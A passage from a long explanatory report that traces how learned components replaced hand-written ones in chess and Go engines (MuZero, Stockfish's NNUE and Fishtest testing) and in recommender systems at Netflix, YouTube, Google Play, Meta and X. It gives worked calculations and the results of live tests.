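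MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its searches in Go took about a tenth of a second during training, but even with up to ten seconds, its learned model worked as well as the exact rules did for AlphaZero. The same algorithm set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best system on 42 of them. Extra search helped much less in Atari and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

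Schrittwieser and colleagues tested whether search helped MuZero learn. They kept its network for the game Ms. Pac-Man but replaced its training with a standard method that uses no search. The changed system learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. They suggest that search results give the network a clearer target than noisy estimates of future reward.

The claim that MuZero mastered chess without being given the rules is true only of how it looked ahead. During training, a conventional program still ran the real games, rejected illegal moves and reported the winner. MuZero also received the list of legal moves for the current position, but not for the future positions it considered.

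### What people still supplied

The five-part comparison shows how far learning had spread between 1959 and 2019:

| Part | Samuel's program | TD-Gammon | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Win, with more pieces as a fixed interim goal | Win, with a bonus for a double win | Win; a draw counts as 0 | Win, or score points in Atari |
| Inputs | Samuel's features | Raw board plus expert features | Raw board, plus facts the rules require | Raw board or screen |
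| Intermediate steps | People wrote the features; the program set most weights | Learned | Learned | Learned, including the effects of moves |
| Search procedure | Minimax with hand-written depth rules | One move ahead; two plies in later versions | Monte Carlo tree search using exact rules | Monte Carlo tree search in a learned model |
| Training examples | Self-play and recorded expert games | Self-play | Self-play | Self-play, or its own play in Atari |

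The search row changed least. Engineers wrote the selection rule, set the number of simulations and chose how to add noise, and training altered none of these. The search is general, however, with no strategy specific to chess or Go. AlphaGo Zero's search even included moves that every earlier Go program had excluded by rule, such as filling in the spaces that keep a player's own stones alive.

People also made many smaller choices. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero received: the rules, a scoring system that works for unfinished games, a network shaped like the board, and the board's symmetries. The list leaves out general engineering decisions, such as the depth of the network, the schedule for reducing the size of training steps, and the search settings, which the team tuned automatically using a network from a preliminary run. The experiment with four networks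 shows that such decisions can change playing strength by hundreds of Elo points.

People's most valuable contribution was probably the game itself, in a form that a computer can run. Assuming roughly 200 moves per game, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run required about 1.6 trillion simulations. The rules gave the correct next position every time with very little computation, and a terrible move harmed nobody. Tesauro had already pointed out that a program learning to trade in financial markets might have only a fixed amount of past data. A recommender has a similar problem. No program can compute how a person would react to a post they have never seen, so the system must either learn from old records, which cover only what it has shown, or experiment on live users.

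The other advantage is that the label z measures winning, which is exactly what the builders of a chess program want, so a program that gets better at predicting and achieving z gets better at the real task. Anyone can check the result by playing a match. For Instagram's ranking formula, by contrast, someone has to decide how much weight to give a like relative to a click, and self-play can't determine that.

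## Replacing the hand-written parts of Stockfish one at a time

AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in almost every part, so its match victories can't show which differences made it stronger. Stockfish's later development is better evidence. Its developers, mostly volunteers, change one thing at a time, play the new version against the old one over thousands of games, and publish the results. Their archive amounts to a long series of ablations, which are experiments that measure the effect of removing or replacing a single component.

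This progress began before Stockfish adopted neural networks. Stockfish 11, the last major release with a purely hand-written evaluation, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero two years earlier, according to its release announcement.

### Testing a change over thousands of games

Most successful changes to Stockfish are worth only a few Elo points. An engine 2 Elo points stronger than its opponent should score about 50.3%, and a few hundred games cannot distinguish that from luck. A system called Fishtest therefore spreads the games over volunteers' computers. By 2023, Stockfish could draw on tens of thousands of processor cores for its tests. The old and new versions play each opening twice, with colours swapped, and Fishtest scores the two games as a pair. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, scoring pairs requires substantially fewer games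 than scoring each game separately.

Nobody fixes the number of games in advance. Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about the size of the gain and stops as soon as the results clearly favour one. For small differences, the running total is approximately

L = N · (t₁ − t₀) · (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2).

N is the number of games so far, and t is the average score minus 0.5, divided by the standard deviation of a game's score. The first hypothesis is that the true value of t is t₀, and the second is that it is t₁. L is the logarithm of how many times more probable the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first, so it rises when the new version does better than the midpoint between t₀ and t₁. The change passes when L reaches about 2.94 and fails when it reaches about −2.94. The value 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 95/5, which keeps the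 chance of a wrong verdict near 5 percent if one of the hypotheses is exactly right.

Fishtest uses normalised Elo for the hypotheses, which is 347 times t. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires a new idea to pass first in short games (10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move) and then in games six times as long. Recent short tests compare a gain of 0 with a gain of 2. Tests of simplifications compare −1.75 with 0.25, which makes them easier to pass, because the developers want simpler code even if it adds no strength.

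Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) records a short test from November 2025 that ran for 63,424 games. The site plays matches with Stockfish's development versions and reproduces the developers' notes. The new version scored 50.29 percent. With a standard deviation of about 0.264, t was 0.0109, and a gain of 2 normalised Elo corresponds to a t₁ of 0.00576. L was therefore 63,424 × 0.00576 × (0.0109 − 0.0029), or about 2.9, and the change passed.

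The method is better at deciding whether to accept a change than at measuring how much the change helps. Changes that score well by luck are more likely to pass, so Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that the estimated gains of accepted changes are too high on average and add up to more than the real progress. The gains reported for whole releases also add up to more than a separate test found. The project's own tests showed gains of up to 50, 46, 46 and 44 points for the four steps from Stockfish 15 to 16, 17, 18 and 19, or up to 186 in all. Next Chess Move's entry for 1 September 2026, four days before the release of Stockfish 19, used a 500-game match to place the then-current version 131 points (±13) above Stockfish 15. Different openings and time limits could account for much of the gap.

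### From a list of concepts to a small network

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, which its developers call the classical evaluation, descended from Shannon's formula. It added up terms for material, pawn structure, the placement of each kind of piece, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space, with separate values for the middlegame and the endgame. Browne and Euwe could use the concept of space but not define it. Stockfish's developers defined it as the number of safe squares on the four central files, from a player's second row to the fourth, counting those just behind the player's own pawns twice.

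People chose the concepts, but they no longer set all the weights by judgement. Fishtest can tune many numbers at once. It nudges each number up or down at random to make one version, makes the opposite changes to create a second, plays the two against each other, and moves the numbers towards the winner's. The neural network that arrived in 2020 therefore competed with expert concepts whose weights had already been automatically tuned and tested for years.

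The network is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network" (the letters are in reverse order), and came from shogi programs. It does the same job as the classical evaluation, but its inputs describe only where the pieces are. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network learned to predict the scores that moderately deep searches had given to millions of positions. It can therefore recognise some of what a search would find without running one.

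In an example from Next Chess Move's entry for 19 June 2021, the two evaluations disagreed about which side was ahead. White was a pawn down. The classical evaluation gave −1.00, a one-pawn advantage for Black, while the network gave +1.54, in White's favour. The network's output has two parts, which from Black's side were +0.57 for material and −2.12 for position. A developer could trace the classical score to particular terms, such as king safety or pawns, but could not break down the network's −2.12 in the same way.

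The engineers kept some task decomposition inside the network. It has eight sets of final layers and uses one of them depending on how many pieces are left. This is a version of the old division between middlegame and endgame, except that training determines what each set computes.

### Why the network runs fast enough

A chess engine that evaluates millions of positions per second has too little time to run a large network on each one. NNUE avoids most of the computation by reusing results from the previous position.

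In the first version that Stockfish adopted, each input is a yes-or-no statement about a king and one other piece, such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". There are 64 squares for the king, 10 kinds of other piece (five for each colour) and 64 squares for that piece, which gives 40,960 inputs. The network uses two sets of these inputs, one for each side's king. At most 30 inputs in each set can be true at once, because a game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings.

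Each of the 256 first-layer units for a view adds up the weights of the inputs that are on. Suppose the sum for one unit is 1.2 and the knight moves from g1 to f3. If the weight is 0.3 for the knight on g1 and 0.5 for the knight on f3, the new sum is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4. The program repeats this for all the units in both views, which takes 1,024 additions and subtractions. Recomputing the sums from scratch with 30 pieces would take about 15,000. A capture requires one more subtraction per unit. If a king moves, every input in that king's view changes, so the program has to recompute all the sums for that view.

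The first layer contains almost 10.5 million weights, but an ordinary move involves only about a thousand of them. The remaining layers have only 32, 32 and 1 units, so the program can recompute them for every position with about 17,000 multiplications. Alpha-beta search suits this arrangement because it moves back and forth between positions that differ by a single move.

The network still slows Stockfish somewhat. On processors that can do many small calculations at once, the engine searches about 80 percent as many positions per second as with the classical evaluation, according to its documentation. As the developers made the updates faster, they used the time saved to run bigger networks. Next Chess Move's entry for 15 August 2021 describes a first layer of 1,024 units per view. The same version mirrored the board so that the king was always on the same side, which halved the number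 of first-layer weights needed. The developers enlarged the layer again, to 1,536 units, according to Next Chess Move's entry for May 2023.

### Removing the classical evaluation

In August 2020 the developers tested the network in 60,000 short games against the same engine with the classical evaluation. It won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 longer games on eight threads, the gain was 89. These tests isolate the effect of the evaluation much better than AlphaZero's match did, because both sides used the same hardware and the same alpha-beta search. The network's potential gain was probably larger, because the developers had tuned that search around the classical evaluation for years. The developers attribute the strength of Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, to the network and to the retuning of the whole engine around it.

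That same month, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, the developers limited the network to positions where material was fairly balanced and kept the faster classical evaluation for the rest. This raised speed by up to 10 percent and made the engine stronger than it was with the network alone. A position where one side is a queen ahead rarely needs a subtle evaluation, and the time saved can go into a deeper search.

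The developers stopped improving the classical code and trained better networks. By the time they removed the classical code in mid-2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Removing it, about a quarter of the program, weakened the engine by only about 2 points in three tests of 100,000 games each. By then the engine used the classical code only in nearly decided positions, whereas the 250-point gap is between engines that rely entirely on one evaluation or the other.

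The 250-point figure is also hard to interpret. A participant in the discussion *Separate NNUE nets progress tests* points out that an old network put into a new engine would perform worse than its own weakness explains, because evaluation and search affect each other. The same objection applies to a classical evaluation in a search tuned for networks.

Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first version with a fully neural evaluation. It replaced the remaining hand-written evaluation with a second, smaller network, which handled positions with a large material difference. Next Chess Move's entry for 4 May 2026 shows that the developers then removed the smaller network, even though the removal failed both no-loss tests, losing about 3 points in short games and half a point over 387,000 very long ones. They accepted the loss to avoid maintaining and training two kinds of network. They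 had also found a game in which the smaller network appeared to misjudge a fortress, a position where the weaker side can hold out despite having much less material. The choice of network depended only on material, so such positions went to the less accurate one.

### Threats and pawn pairs

The developers had kept the classical code partly because its concepts might become extra inputs to the network. When they removed the code, they noted that this idea "did not materialize", according to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. Two years later, however, they added inputs based on chess concepts.

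Each threat input in Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, represents a pair of pieces and is on when the first attacks the square of the second. For example, a white knight on f3 and a black pawn on e5 turn one on. The classical evaluation also scored threats, but with a bonus for each kind of threat that people had defined. The new inputs encode only that the relation exists, and the network learns its value in training.

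The older inputs already contained enough information to work out every attack. But the first layer can only add up contributions from individual pieces and their relation to the king, so the small layers after it have to work out interactions between other pieces. A larger network could learn more of these interactions, but it would slow the search. Supplying attacks directly as inputs lets the first layer handle them, and that layer takes little computation to update.

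The threat inputs slowed the engine, though, because moving one piece can block or open the lines of several others, so a move changes many inputs. Pohl reports in *Stockfish TI is coming* that earlier versions had lost strength in short games because of this slowdown. The work took more than half a year and drew on other open-source engines, including Monty and PlentyChess, which had tried similar inputs.

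The test records show the separate effects of some of the later changes. The gains below come from the wins and losses in Next Chess Move's entries. They are uncertain by a point or more, and those for accepted changes are probably a little high.

| Change | Entry | Elo, short games | Elo, long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat inputs added | Next Chess Move, 12 November 2025 | +2.0 | +3.8 |
| Search settings retuned for the new network | Next Chess Move, 22 November 2025 | −0.3 | +2.6 |
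| Inputs added for pawns blocked by pawns | Next Chess Move, 2 April 2026 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| New rule for when to search less deeply | Next Chess Move, 10 July 2026 | +1.6 | +1.1 |

In still longer games, the threat inputs gained about 7 points. That fits the explanation above, since a speed penalty matters less when there is more time. On ARM processors, the kind in most phones, they gained about 14 points in long games.

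Stockfish 18 was up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17, but up to 20 of those points came with Stockfish 17.1, before the threat inputs were added. If the inputs and the retuning that followed were worth 6 to 10 points together, they account for roughly a quarter to two fifths of the remaining 26. Stockfish 18 also included better search, better use of processors and a new training procedure.

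Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 points over Stockfish 18 and added inputs for pairs of pawns, including the doubled pawns that Shannon's formula penalised. Like the inputs for blocked pawns, these arrived alongside many other changes, including new training methods and the removal of the small network. The release notes give no separate figure for the pawn-pair inputs, so their share of the gain is unclear.

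Testing also led the developers to remove some inputs that the designers had guessed would help. In February 2026 they dropped the inputs for pieces attacking a king. The smaller network passed the short no-loss test and saved 13 megabytes (Next Chess Move, 4 February 2026). The next version dropped all king-related threats. Attacks on the king are among the first things a chess teacher would list, but the network's other inputs evidently provided enough information.

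### A self-play teacher and a hand-written search

The scores in Stockfish's training data now come largely from Leela Chess Zero, the open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. Leela's network is much larger than Stockfish's and usually runs on a graphics processor. The Leela team supplied billions of positions for Stockfish 14 in 2021, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. By Stockfish 19 the training set had grown to hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.

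Training a small network to reproduce a larger one's judgements is called distillation. It lets Stockfish benefit from self-play without running Leela's network during a game. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions per second, about four times Deep Blue's average in 1997.

Most of the search code is still written by hand. A typical example is the July 2026 rule in the table, which makes the program examine a position's moves less deeply if the position already looks far better than the search requires. This one rule needed more than 290,000 games to pass Fishtest. Stockfish's search also keeps a "correction history", which adjusts the network's scores when searches of similar positions have shown them to be too high or too low. The program learns these corrections as it plays, but people designed the mechanism.

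| Part | Stockfish 11 | Stockfish 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Win | Win; the network learns to match Leela's scores |
| Inputs | Experts' concepts | Piece positions, plus threats and pawn pairs that people chose |
| Intermediate steps | A weighted sum with tuned weights | Learned, within a structure that engineers designed |
| Search procedure | Hand-written alpha-beta, with tuned settings | Hand-written alpha-beta, with tuned settings |
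| Training examples | None; test games guided the tuning | Positions scored by a self-play network |

This combination has been at least as successful in competition as the more fully learned design. In 2023 Stockfish was winning the major engine tournaments, with Leela as its opponent in most of the finals. The two engines use different hardware, so the results don't isolate the effect of the search. They do show that a hand-written search guided by a learned evaluation can still win at the highest level.

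Stockfish has not improved at everything as its rating has risen. In *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11*, Uski gave each version ten seconds on each of 600 positions with a forced checkmate at least 16 moves away. Stockfish 11 found 288 of the mates, Stockfish 18 found 268 and Stockfish 19 found 243. This is one forum user's test of an unusual skill, and changes to the search may have contributed to the decline as much as the network did. Fishtest selects changes that win more games, and finding a very long forced mate seldom changes the result of a game that the stronger side is already winning.

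### Chess networks that play without search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the opposite experiment in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), removing the search and keeping the learning. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced about 15 billion scores and would have taken one processor some 24 years. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on these scores to predict the chance of winning after a given move. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction.

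The largest version, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was about 2300, roughly 400 points below Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move. The two ratings are effectively on separate scales, because people on Lichess seldom play against programs. But Ruoss and colleagues also found that the network made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more severely than people do.

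Some of the losses occurred because the network did not plan. In a completely winning position, many moves have a predicted winning chance of nearly 100 percent, and the network could keep choosing among them without ever delivering checkmate. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose the move in some of these positions. The network's input also included only the current board, so it could not detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw.

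The network's training also depended on search. Its labels came from Stockfish's search, and Stockfish 16's evaluation had itself learned from Leela's data. The experiment shows that a network can learn much of what a search finds, given a large amount of training, but it doesn't show that a network could have reached this level without labels produced by search.

Monroe and Chalmers later matched the earlier network's strength with about a thirtieth of the computation in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), mainly by better representing how squares relate to one another. As with Stockfish's threat inputs, people improved a learned system by changing how it represents the board. Another DeepMind team, Schultz and colleagues, restored search in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024). Their language model became substantially stronger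 when it could look ahead, and reached grandmaster level while considering about as many positions per move as a human grandmaster does.

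## What recommender papers and released code show about hand-written features

Engineers have also replaced many hand-written parts of recommenders with learned ones, but outsiders cannot follow the changes test by test as they can with Stockfish. The public evidence comes from a research contest, company papers, and code that Twitter (now X) released in 2023 and 2026.

### Features learned from film ratings

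In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Contestants received more than 100 million ratings on a scale of one to five stars. Netflix measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Cinematch scored 0.9525, which means its predictions were typically off by almost one star. Winning required a score of 0.8572 or less.

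A common method at the time predicted a customer's rating of a film from the same customer's ratings of similar films. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, reported that matrix factorisation worked better. This method gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers, called factors. Koren and Bell explain that the method infers the factors automatically from users' feedback, so nobody has to label a film as a comedy. A common form of the prediction is

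rating = μ + b(customer) + b(film) + p · q.

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and the two b terms are how much this customer's ratings and this film's ratings usually differ from that average. The lists p and q hold the customer's and the film's factors. To get p · q, the program multiplies the matching entries and adds the results.

Suppose the average rating is 3.6 stars, the customer usually gives 0.2 less and the film usually gets 0.4 more. If the customer's factors p are (1.2, −0.5) and the film's factors q are (0.8, 0.4), then p · q is 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76, and the predicted rating is 3.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.76 = 4.56. If the customer actually gave 4 stars, the prediction was 0.56 too high. With a step size of 0.1, training changes the factors to about (1.16, −0.52) and (0.73, 0.43), which lowers p · q to 0.62. Training repeats this many times over all the ratings.

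Some of the resulting factors matched ideas people already had, such as how quirky a film is. According to Koren and colleagues, others had no interpretation at all.

The contestants still wrote a good deal by hand. R-bloggers' *Winning the Netflix Prize* lists several adjustments they devised, including one that let a rating depend on how many people had already rated the film. It quotes the winners, who singled out these simple correction terms among the many new contributions.

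The team that won the Netflix Prize in July 2009, with a score of 0.8567, blended many models instead of relying on a single method. An earlier entry from a strong team, described in *The BellKor 2008 Solution to the Netflix Prize* (2008), was a weighted sum of more than 100 sets of predictions and scored 0.8643. Blending helps because different models make partly different errors. If two models each have an error of 0.90 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, their average has an error of about 0.877, an improvement of 2.5 percent and a quarter of what the prize required. Members of the winning team later tested blending on the same data with five kinds of model, and the blend beat each model alone, according to VideoLectures' *Combining Predictions for Accurate Recommender Systems* (2010).

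Most of the benefit came from a few models. In 2007 the BellKor team combined 107 sets of predictions, but three of them were enough to reach a root-mean-square error of 0.8793. The team advised others to look for substantially different approaches instead of refining one. People designed the different models, and training determined the factors and the weights in the blend.

### What Google's engineers still wrote in 2016

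*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system with two neural networks, one to retrieve a few hundred videos from millions and one to rank them. The retrieval network learned a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every video. It represented a user partly by averaging the embeddings of the videos the user had watched, so this representation could change with each new video watched.

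The ranking network used hundreds of features, and engineers still had to design many of them. According to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary that quotes the paper at length, the YouTube team spent "considerable engineering resources" turning raw data into useful inputs. The main difficulty was representing the sequence of a user's actions and how it related to the video being ranked. A count of the videos a user has watched from one channel captures part of that history but leaves out their order and timing.

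The engineers also chose the objective. They ranked videos by expected watch time because ranking by clicks promoted deceptive videos that people soon abandoned. To predict watch time, they trained the network to tell clicked videos from unclicked ones, but weighted each click by the minutes watched. Suppose a video appears 100 times and gets four clicks, each followed by five minutes of viewing. The weighted odds of a click are (4 × 5) / 96, or about 0.208, close to the true average of 0.2 minutes per appearance.

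The same year, another Google team compared hand-written and learned features in the Google Play app store. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (2016) describes an old ranking model that relied on combinations such as "the user has installed Netflix and is now seeing Pandora", each with its own weight. Such a feature records which pairs have led to installations, but it is useless for pairs missing from the data. Embeddings can handle new pairs because similar apps get similar lists of numbers. They can also generalise too far and lead to irrelevant recommendations for people with unusual tastes.

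The team's combined model added the output of the hand-written combinations to that of a neural network, and training adjusted both together. The outputs are log odds, the logarithm of the chance of an installation divided by the chance of no installation. For example, a network output of −2.0 alone corresponds to a 12 percent chance. If the Netflix–Pandora combination has a weight of +0.7, the total is −1.3, or 21 percent.

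Each version served 1 percent of users for three weeks:

| Ranking model | Accuracy on recorded data (AUC) | App installations, live |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written combinations (old system) | 0.726 | Baseline |
| Neural network alone | 0.722 | +2.9% |
| Both together | 0.728 | +3.9% |

The network alone beat a highly tuned set of hand-written combinations. Adding back just one family of them, which paired installed apps with the app on display, gained about another 1 percent. In this product, learning could replace most of the hand-written combinations, but replacing all of them gave worse results.

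### Learning from logs instead of self-play

The middle column of the table shows how often a model scores an app the user installed above one the user did not. By that measure the network alone was worse than the old system, yet it did better with real users. The Google team suggested that such gaps arise because recorded data are fixed, while a live system can make new recommendations and learn from the responses.

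Unlike self-play, logs cover only what an earlier system showed, and this can make a model's predictions wrong. Suppose that system showed video A to 1,000 assorted people, of whom 100 clicked, and video B to ten fans of its creator, of whom five clicked. In the logs, A's click rate is 10 percent and B's is 50 percent. A model without data on who the fans are may predict that everyone prefers B, and only showing B to other people would correct that prediction.

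*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2026), a set of notes on the 2016 paper, explains that YouTube's engineers reduced this problem by training on all watches, including those that no recommendation had prompted. They also had to correct a bias towards the past. Most videos are popular only briefly, but a model trained on several weeks of logs learns their average popularity over the whole period. The engineers therefore gave the network the age of each training example as an input and set that age to zero for live recommendations.

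Recommenders have plenty of data. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) repeats an estimate that every day they can produce the equivalent of hundreds of training sets for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In self-play, each improvement also gave the program a stronger opponent and better search results to learn from. A better recommender changes what people see, but it doesn't make their reactions a better guide to what is good for them.

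### Meta's sequence of user actions

Eight years after the YouTube paper, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) addressed the difficulty of representing a user's history at Meta. According to the paper, Meta's older models were networks that took in thousands of features, most of them hand-written summaries such as the share of posts on a given topic that a user had clicked. The new model instead receives the history itself, as an ordered sequence of posts, each followed by what the user did with it.

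The engineers turned the old inputs that change slowly, such as the user's language or the creators the user follows, into extra entries in the sequence at the points where they changed. They dropped the counts and ratios because the sequence already contained the events used to calculate them.

To rank a new post, the model places it at the end of the sequence and predicts the user's next action:

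p(next action | post 1, action 1, post 2, action 2, …, new post).

The new model does this with attention, which transformers use to determine which earlier entries matter for the current one. Suppose a user has seen 200 posts about hiking and clicked 50 of them. The older model receives the ratio 0.25. The new one can compare a new hiking post with each of the 200 and collect the user's actions on them. It can also use the timing, so 50 clicks last week can count differently from 50 clicks last year.

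Standard attention would lose the number of related events, which a counter keeps. It scales its weights to add up to 1, so clicking on one hiking post in four looks much the same whether the user has seen four of them or 200. Zhai and colleagues removed this scaling because the number of related events indicates how strong a preference is. On artificial data, their version put the right item among its top ten suggestions 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent with the scaling. The engineers no longer wrote the counter by hand, but they used what they knew about counters to design the network.

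They then compared models on Meta's own data. The measure below is the model's prediction error relative to the error from always guessing the average rate. Lower is better, and Meta regards a difference of 0.001 as significant. "Engagement" and "consumption" stand for two main kinds of user action that the paper does not identify.

| Ranking model | Engagement error | Consumption error |
|---|---|---|
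| Older model, all features | 0.4982 | 0.7842 |
| Older model, only the new model's inputs | 0.5053 | 0.7925 |
| New model, only items the user interacted with | 0.4851 | 0.7903 |
| New model, full sequence | 0.4845 | 0.7645 |

The second row shows that the older model needed its hand-written features. The new model did better without them, so it presumably recovers much of the same information from the sequence. The third row shows that the other entries, which people had chosen to include, mattered too. Without them, the new model kept nearly all of its advantage in engagement but predicted consumption worse than the older model did.

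In a live-traffic test, the new ranking model raised the engagement metric by 12.4 percent and the consumption metric by 4.4 percent. These are large gains over a system that hundreds of people had worked on for years. But they do not measure the effect of removing hand-written features, because the architecture, the training method and the amount of computation changed at the same time. The new model's design required 285 times as much computation, which was practical for Meta because the model processes a user's history once and reuses the result for many posts. The comparison also did not include a version of the new model with the old counts and ratios added back.

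The offline results were only a rough guide to the live ones. By Meta's rule of thumb, reducing error by 0.001 usually improves the main product metrics by about 0.5 percent. On that basis, the new model's reductions would imply gains of about 7 percent in engagement and 10 percent in consumption. The actual gain was larger than that in engagement and smaller in consumption. The rule may refer to somewhat different metrics, but the size of these gaps suggests why companies insist on live tests.

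For retrieval, adding the new model as an extra source of posts raised engagement by 6.2 percent, while replacing the main existing source with it raised engagement by 5.1 percent. The gap was wider for consumption, which rose 5.0 percent with the addition and 1.9 percent with the replacement. The older source evidently still found some useful posts that the new model missed.

Not all companies have followed Meta in dropping hand-written features. *Action is All You Need* (2025) argues that these features always lose information and so limit how good a recommender can become. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), however, combines a model of the user's history with a rich set of engineered features, and mentions another industrial system, MTGR, that also keeps them. Either approach can be right, depending on the computing power available. A ratio takes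 little computation to use and summarizes a history that may be too long to process within a few milliseconds. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that older models may do better when computing power is scarce.

The weakness that the Google Play team tried to correct has also persisted. *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail* (October 2026) is about restoring memorisation in the newer kind of model, for both retrieval and ranking.

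### What X removed from its code and what it kept

X published the code behind its main feed in January 2026 and a larger update in May, which makes it possible to check a stronger claim. The accompanying description, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, states that X has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (here, hand-written rules). A transformer adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1 now uses a user's past actions to predict how they will react to each post.

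The claim is roughly right about how the ranking model estimates relevance. Twitter's 2023 ranker used hundreds of engineered features, while the new one mainly receives codes that identify the user, the posts, their authors and the user's earlier actions. But "every single" is an overstatement even for the ranking model. An independent walk-through of the May code, also titled *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), shows a function that sorts posts by age into one-hour groups, up to 80 hours. Engineers chose that feature, although training determines how the model uses it.

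The May update also added code that fetches engagement counts and scores for mutual follows, but their role is less clear. The developer arasmehmet, who went through the files, concluded that the missing parts make it impossible to prove how everything connects in the live system.

Outside the ranking model, many hand-written rules remain. PPC Land (2026) counted ten filters before scoring and two after selection. Among other things, they remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts with words the user has muted. Some of these rules carry out a user's explicit instructions, so there would be little point in having a model guess at them. In other cases, a learned component now makes the judgement. The May release, for example, includes classifiers that use Grok to detect spam and policy violations.

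Two further rules change the order of posts after the model has made its predictions. One lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, and the other adjusts posts from accounts that the user does not follow. *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* describes the second adjustment as a penalty. In the walk-through's simplified form, the calculation is

final score = Σ (weight × predicted probability) × decay^(author's earlier posts) × out-of-network factor.

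Suppose the decay is 0.5 and the out-of-network factor is 0.8 (both invented). A followed author's second post has a weighted sum of 0.90, which the decay cuts to 0.45. A stranger's first post has a weighted sum of 0.60, which the out-of-network factor cuts to 0.48. The stranger's post now ranks higher, although its weighted sum of the model's predictions was lower.

The weights in the sum are the most important numbers that people still control. They determine how much a predicted like, reply or block counts, as the weights in Instagram's value formula do. A file published with Twitter's 2023 code listed values for them. CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, reported that a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply 27 times as much as a retweet. A user reporting the post counted about −369, on a scale where a like counted 0.5. A predicted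 0.1 percent chance of a report therefore lowered the post's score by about 0.369 points, enough to cancel a 74 percent chance of a like.

The 2026 code includes the formula but not the values of its weights. According to *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the weights are settings that X can change while the system is running, without retraining the model. X could therefore make the feed favour or discourage arguments in an afternoon without changing the published code.

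| Part | Twitter, 2023 | X, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Weighted sum of ten predicted reactions; weights published | Weighted sum of 22 predicted signals; weights not published |
| Inputs | Hundreds of engineered features | Mainly identity codes and past actions, plus the post's age |
| Intermediate steps | A neural ranker and several separate models | One transformer for ranking; two linked networks for retrieval |
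| Search procedure | Staged pipeline with filters and rules | Staged pipeline with filters and rules |
| Training examples | Users' logged behaviour | Users' logged behaviour |

Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that having fewer hand-written rules has made the code easier to read but less informative about why a post appears. Earlier code openly singled out posts by Musk and by Republicans and Democrats, whereas any such preference would now be inside the trained model. Wiedemann expects the model to favour populist and right-wing accounts because it learns from likes and replies, which angry posts attract in large numbers. This mechanism is plausible, but the released code cannot confirm or refute it.

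### The missing weights, data and failures

Twitter's 2023 release also had gaps. CSMaP noted that it lacked key parameters, feature sets, trained weights and data, and Fortune (2023) reported that important parts of the system depended on machine-learning models the release did not define. Those gaps mattered less when more of the system's behaviour was in the code.

X's January 2026 release again left out the trained model and the data, and it also omitted the advertising code that Musk had promised. PPC Land found no development history either, because X had published the whole system in a single update. Musk said that no other social media company offered as much, but conceded that the algorithm was "dumb" and needed massive improvements, according to a report carried by LexisNexis.

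The May update added code for placing advertisements and a small trained model that outsiders can run. The model has two layers and shows how the parts fit together, but its recommendations may not match those of the much larger system that serves X's users. Outsiders can confirm that the published code contains a filter, but they cannot feed in a real user's history to find out why a particular post came first.

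Company papers have different gaps. Zhai and colleagues report live results that no code release could provide, but Meta chose the baseline, ran the test and did not name the metrics. Papers also focus on the version that worked. Fishtest lists both failed and successful changes to Stockfish, so anyone can count how many ideas it took to find a good one. For recommenders, nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts to remove hand-written features failed, or how often engineers put the features back.

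## Live-traffic tests of single-model recommenders against staged pipelines

Meta and X put trained models inside their recommenders but kept the separate stages. In 2025 Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, began testing a single-model recommender, in which one trained model does both retrieval and ranking. Other companies followed, and several have published live-traffic tests against their staged pipelines. The new systems usually performed better, mostly by a few percent or less. In several of them, however, a second component still chooses among the model's suggestions.

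### How one model can replace retrieval and ranking

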